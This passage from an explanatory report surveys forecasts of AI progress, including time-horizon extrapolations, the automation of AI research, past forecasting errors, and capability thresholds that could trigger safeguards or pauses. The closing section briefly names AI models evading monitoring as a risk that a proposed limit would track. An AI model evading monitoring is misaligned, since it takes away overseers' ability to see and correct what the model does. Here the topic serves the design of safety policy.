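Epoch AI's remaining reason has held up better. Someone answering an email about a job has to know whether they want the job, and someone following up on a project has to know what people agreed in conversation. An AI system can easily get access to a calendar, but to know what people agreed in the corridor, it would need someone to record the conversation, which raises problems of privacy and manners. In the slowest-ability table, access to this kind of information would be a row with no doubling time, because it depends on what people are willing to share.

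### Forecasting the automation of AI research

The most detailed forecasts concern AI research. Many come from the AI Futures Project, which in 2025 published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) begins with the same calculation as above. The forecasters extrapolate METR's trend, guess which horizon would be enough for an "Automated Coder" that could replace a company's whole coding staff, and find the date when the trend reaches that horizon. They then adjust the date because growth in computing power may slow, AI may speed up its own development, and later doublings may be easier or harder than earlier ones.

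The last adjustment has a large effect. Ten doublings at 3.6 months each take 36 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total falls to 23 months, and if each takes 10% more, it rises to 57 months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this setting alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. We can't tell from METR's data which value is right, because several growth curves fit them equally well.

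The guess about the threshold also changes. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time of four months, down from 5.5 months. These and other changes moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

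This model already includes a second ability that researchers need, which the AI Futures Project calls research taste. It is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Until AI has enough taste of its own, people supply it while AI writes the code, so AI can speed up research before it can do research alone. The model therefore combines the slowest-ability rule with the case where people supply the ability AI lacks.

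In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The three forecasters added two methods, one based on revenue and one on uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

Their simplest uplift forecast works like the horizon forecast. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 and judged that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. He assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The starting value is uncertain. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low. The wait would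 be 13 months with a starting value of 4 and 33 months with 1.2.

Uplift is also a single number, but it suits this question better than a horizon does. If engineers still have to do the parts that AI is bad at, uplift stays low no matter how good AI is at everything else. Uplift therefore reflects AI's weak abilities without anyone having to list them.

### From task lengths to a share of the work

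Another approach is to forecast what share of the work AI can do. METR's simpler model, which Thomas Kwa wrote in about 15 hours, does not use time horizons and has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. In it, the share of AI research that AI can automate rises along a logistic curve as effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) increases. People do the remaining tasks, and their time is the bottleneck. The model's median forecast is that AI will automate 99% of AI research in 2032.

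This model has one ability but lets tasks differ in how much of it they require. The steepness of the logistic curve reflects how widely they differ. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute at the steepest setting Kwa considers, and about 240 million times as much at the flattest. Kwa calls his parameter values "basically educated guesses", so the forecast can include unevenness but can't be used to estimate it.

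In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate from METR's horizon trend and the distribution of task lengths. He assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of tasks above a given length falls by the same factor whenever the length doubles. Suppose 20% of AI research tasks are longer than the current horizon. If each doubling of the horizon halves that share, two doublings leave 5% out of reach. If each doubling removes only 30% of it, two doublings leave almost 10%. On the same horizon trend, AI can therefore automate a job quickly or slowly, depending on how many very long tasks the job contains.

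Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more computing power or human researchers. In his model, AI would have to become capable of a larger share of research tasks and also do more research per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do. Neither improvement can make up for the other, so the slower one limits how fast AI progresses. Progress keeps accelerating only if the rate of return on each is above 1.

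His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both have wide intervals that include values below 1. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency is lower than capability in 80% of them. But the capability estimate relies on METR's software-heavy tasks and on task length as the measure of which tasks AI can do. If the horizon for research judgement grew five times more slowly than the horizon for software, the central estimate for capability would fall to about 0.7. Capability would then be the bottleneck, and progress would not keep accelerating.

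### One fast field or all of them?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply changed its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI will probably make human AI researchers obsolete in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

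Their main evidence was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. From this they estimated that progress was already 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

Outsiders can't easily check which abilities the speed-up covers, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, mainly to keep it from competitors. Still, METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This counts against the idea that AI research depends on a second ability that improves more slowly, though such a bottleneck may not appear until the faster abilities are further ahead.

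Extending forecasts from AI research to other fields is more doubtful. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that faster AI research is no evidence that AI will soon match experts in other fields. People who expect slow progress in those fields usually think developers will lack data from them, and METR's assessment doesn't address this. He finds it plausible that hard-to-check tasks will hold AI back, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

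The forum post *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) splits the AI Futures model's research taste into two abilities. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which a developer can check by running the larger experiment. The other is judging whether an improvement on a test corresponds to anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If both improve by 3 standard deviations a year, AI overtakes top experts in June 2027, but if the second improves by only 0.5 a year, this happens in February 2029.

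Counted from the date of the post, the wait grows from 7 months to 27, about four times as long, although the slow ability improves at a sixth of the rate. It grows less than sixfold because the rates apply to a year of progress at the 2025 pace, and progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. A slow ability adds less delay if the faster abilities help to improve it. The rate of 0.5 is an assumption, though, and the whole forecast depends on it. METR's judgement tasks could eventually supply a measured rate, but so far the apparent trend on them depends too much on where METR sets the pass mark.

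### A forecast without a threshold

Mertens and colleagues expect that by 2030 the best models will complete most of the written tasks in their survey at a minimally sufficient quality 88% to 97% of the time. For work better than an average worker's, the range is 78% to 91%.

The calculation uses failure rates, which halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Leading models failed about 30% of 90-minute tasks in the third quarter of 2025. If that rate halves every 2.5 years, it will be about 9% at the start of 2030.

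Success hardly depends on task length in this survey, so the forecast is for success rates to rise gradually at every length, which would give workers some warning. Mertens and colleagues call the forecast an upper bound because it assumes that recent progress continues. It also covers only tasks where the prompt contains all the information needed. If nine out of ten answers are usable, a manager still has to find the bad one, and a forecast of average success rates doesn't show how long that takes.

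The forecasts differ more in what they assume about unevenness than in the trends they start from:

| Forecast | What it extrapolates | Unevenness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, February 2026 | Computing power and efficiency | One ability, tasks of varying difficulty | AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032 |
| Mertens and colleagues, July 2026 | Success rates on written tasks | Separate rates by task length | 88% to 97% success by 2030 |
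| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Time horizon and efficiency | Efficiency separate, tasks differ only in length | Lasting acceleration in 49% of simulations |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Pace of progress at Anthropic | Coding and research taste | AI probably replaces AI researchers in 2027 |
| ronbodkin, November 2026 | The same, with research taste split | One part improves six times more slowly | AI overtakes top experts in February 2029 |

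### Were the simple trends right?

Adding slowly improving abilities to a forecast almost always makes its predicted dates later, and recent forecasts have mostly been too late already. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitics, and the public were among those who underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

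Even Todd, whose forecasts were bolder than most, greatly underestimated AI progress. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and AI reached that in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though Todd notes that formally validating the result could take several years.

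He attributes his errors partly to the scale. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step on a logistic curve as a rise from 10% to 20%, since both roughly double the odds of success. Someone who expects scores to rise by the same number of percentage points each year will underestimate progress whenever scores start near zero.

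Forecasts for 2025 alone were better. Epoch AI found that the median forecaster was almost exactly right about FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and about 13 percentage points too low on OSWorld. The largest miss was on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. At least one bolder forecast overestimated the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February 2026 that the quantities in the AI 2027 scenario had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The estimate has since risen to between 70% and 90%.

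Todd's scoring can't show whether forecasters who stressed unevenness did worse, because he groups forecasters by occupation and not by how uneven they expected AI to be. But Todd himself overestimated the gap between AI's performance on difficult problems with known answers and its performance on new mathematics. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. In effect, his forecast included a second ability that would improve more slowly, but that ability improved faster than he expected.

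Uneven abilities speed up AI progress when AI is strong at the tasks that matter for it. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the forecaster had expected time horizons on easy-to-check software tasks to be about four times longer than on METR's suite, but they seem to be about 20 times longer, and possibly more than 100. He had underestimated how uneven AI is, and correcting this made him expect faster progress, because AI was already more useful for AI research than he had thought.

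His earlier forecast shows how quickly a threshold can become reachable. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he judged it unlikely that AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. A working month is about 167 hours, or 5.8 doublings from the three hours that AI reached in April 2026. If the 80% horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month in January 2028.

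Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. They were right to expect a gap between benchmark scores and economic effects, even though they misjudged the scores.

Forecasting questions also favour the abilities that improve fastest. Contest organizers need questions that they can settle within a year or two, so they tend to choose benchmarks with automatic scoring, which developers find easiest to train for. No contest asked about running a hospital ward, so forecasters could not lose points for overestimating AI's progress there. A fairer test would score forecasts separately for different kinds of work. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has a suitable design, with two predictions each for game play, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. In each area, it predicts one task that the forecaster thought AI was 80% likely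 to manage by the end of the year and a harder one at 20%. But ten predictions are too few to show anything except a very large difference between areas.

### Capability measures as triggers

Companies and governments can also use capability measures to decide when to add safeguards or stop development. The fastest-improving ability usually matters most for these decisions, because one dangerous ability is enough to make a system dangerous.

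Take the two abilities from the start, one with a horizon of 40 hours and the other with a horizon of 48 minutes, both doubling every 3.6 months. Suppose developers want to pause when a system reaches 160 hours in either. The first ability will reach that limit in seven months. If developers instead track the average of the two on a logarithmic scale, it will reach 160 hours after 17 months. By then the first ability will have a horizon of about 1,130 hours, seven times the limit.

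OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers pretraining loss a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR researcher who thinks such a limit is much better than one on computing power alone, because much of the recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

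Kaplan gives three drawbacks of a limit based on loss. Loss doesn't reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning, developers can change it through how they train and test the model, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. In his examples, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit set between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

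Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 are even further apart, at 127 and 149 with about the same loss. He also reports Anthropic's concern that developers could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train.

Models can also reach a fixed limit sooner than planned if progress speeds up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit 0.02 below the current loss would have been 11 months away at the old rate but is six or seven weeks away at the new one.

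Even so, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a loss limit would be good, though weaker than other proposals for slowing development. They worry that developers would game it, but consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They also list problems that Pachocki acknowledges, such as the difficulty of comparing companies' figures and the fact that nobody knows how low loss can go.

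Anthropic prefers several measures. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Kaplan's December proposal combines overall capability with a model's ability to evade monitoring and the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. Of these three, only overall capability resembles the scales that forecasters use. A model's overall capability could stay level while it got much better at evading monitoring, and a limit on evasion would catch this.

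More triggers also mean more false alarms. If each of five measures has a 10% chance of wrongly crossing its limit in a given year, and the errors are independent, developers who had agreed to stop at any alarm would have a 41% chance of facing at least one false alarm that year and stopping needlessly. They could set the limits higher, at the risk of missing a real danger, or treat a single alarm as a reason to investigate before stopping.
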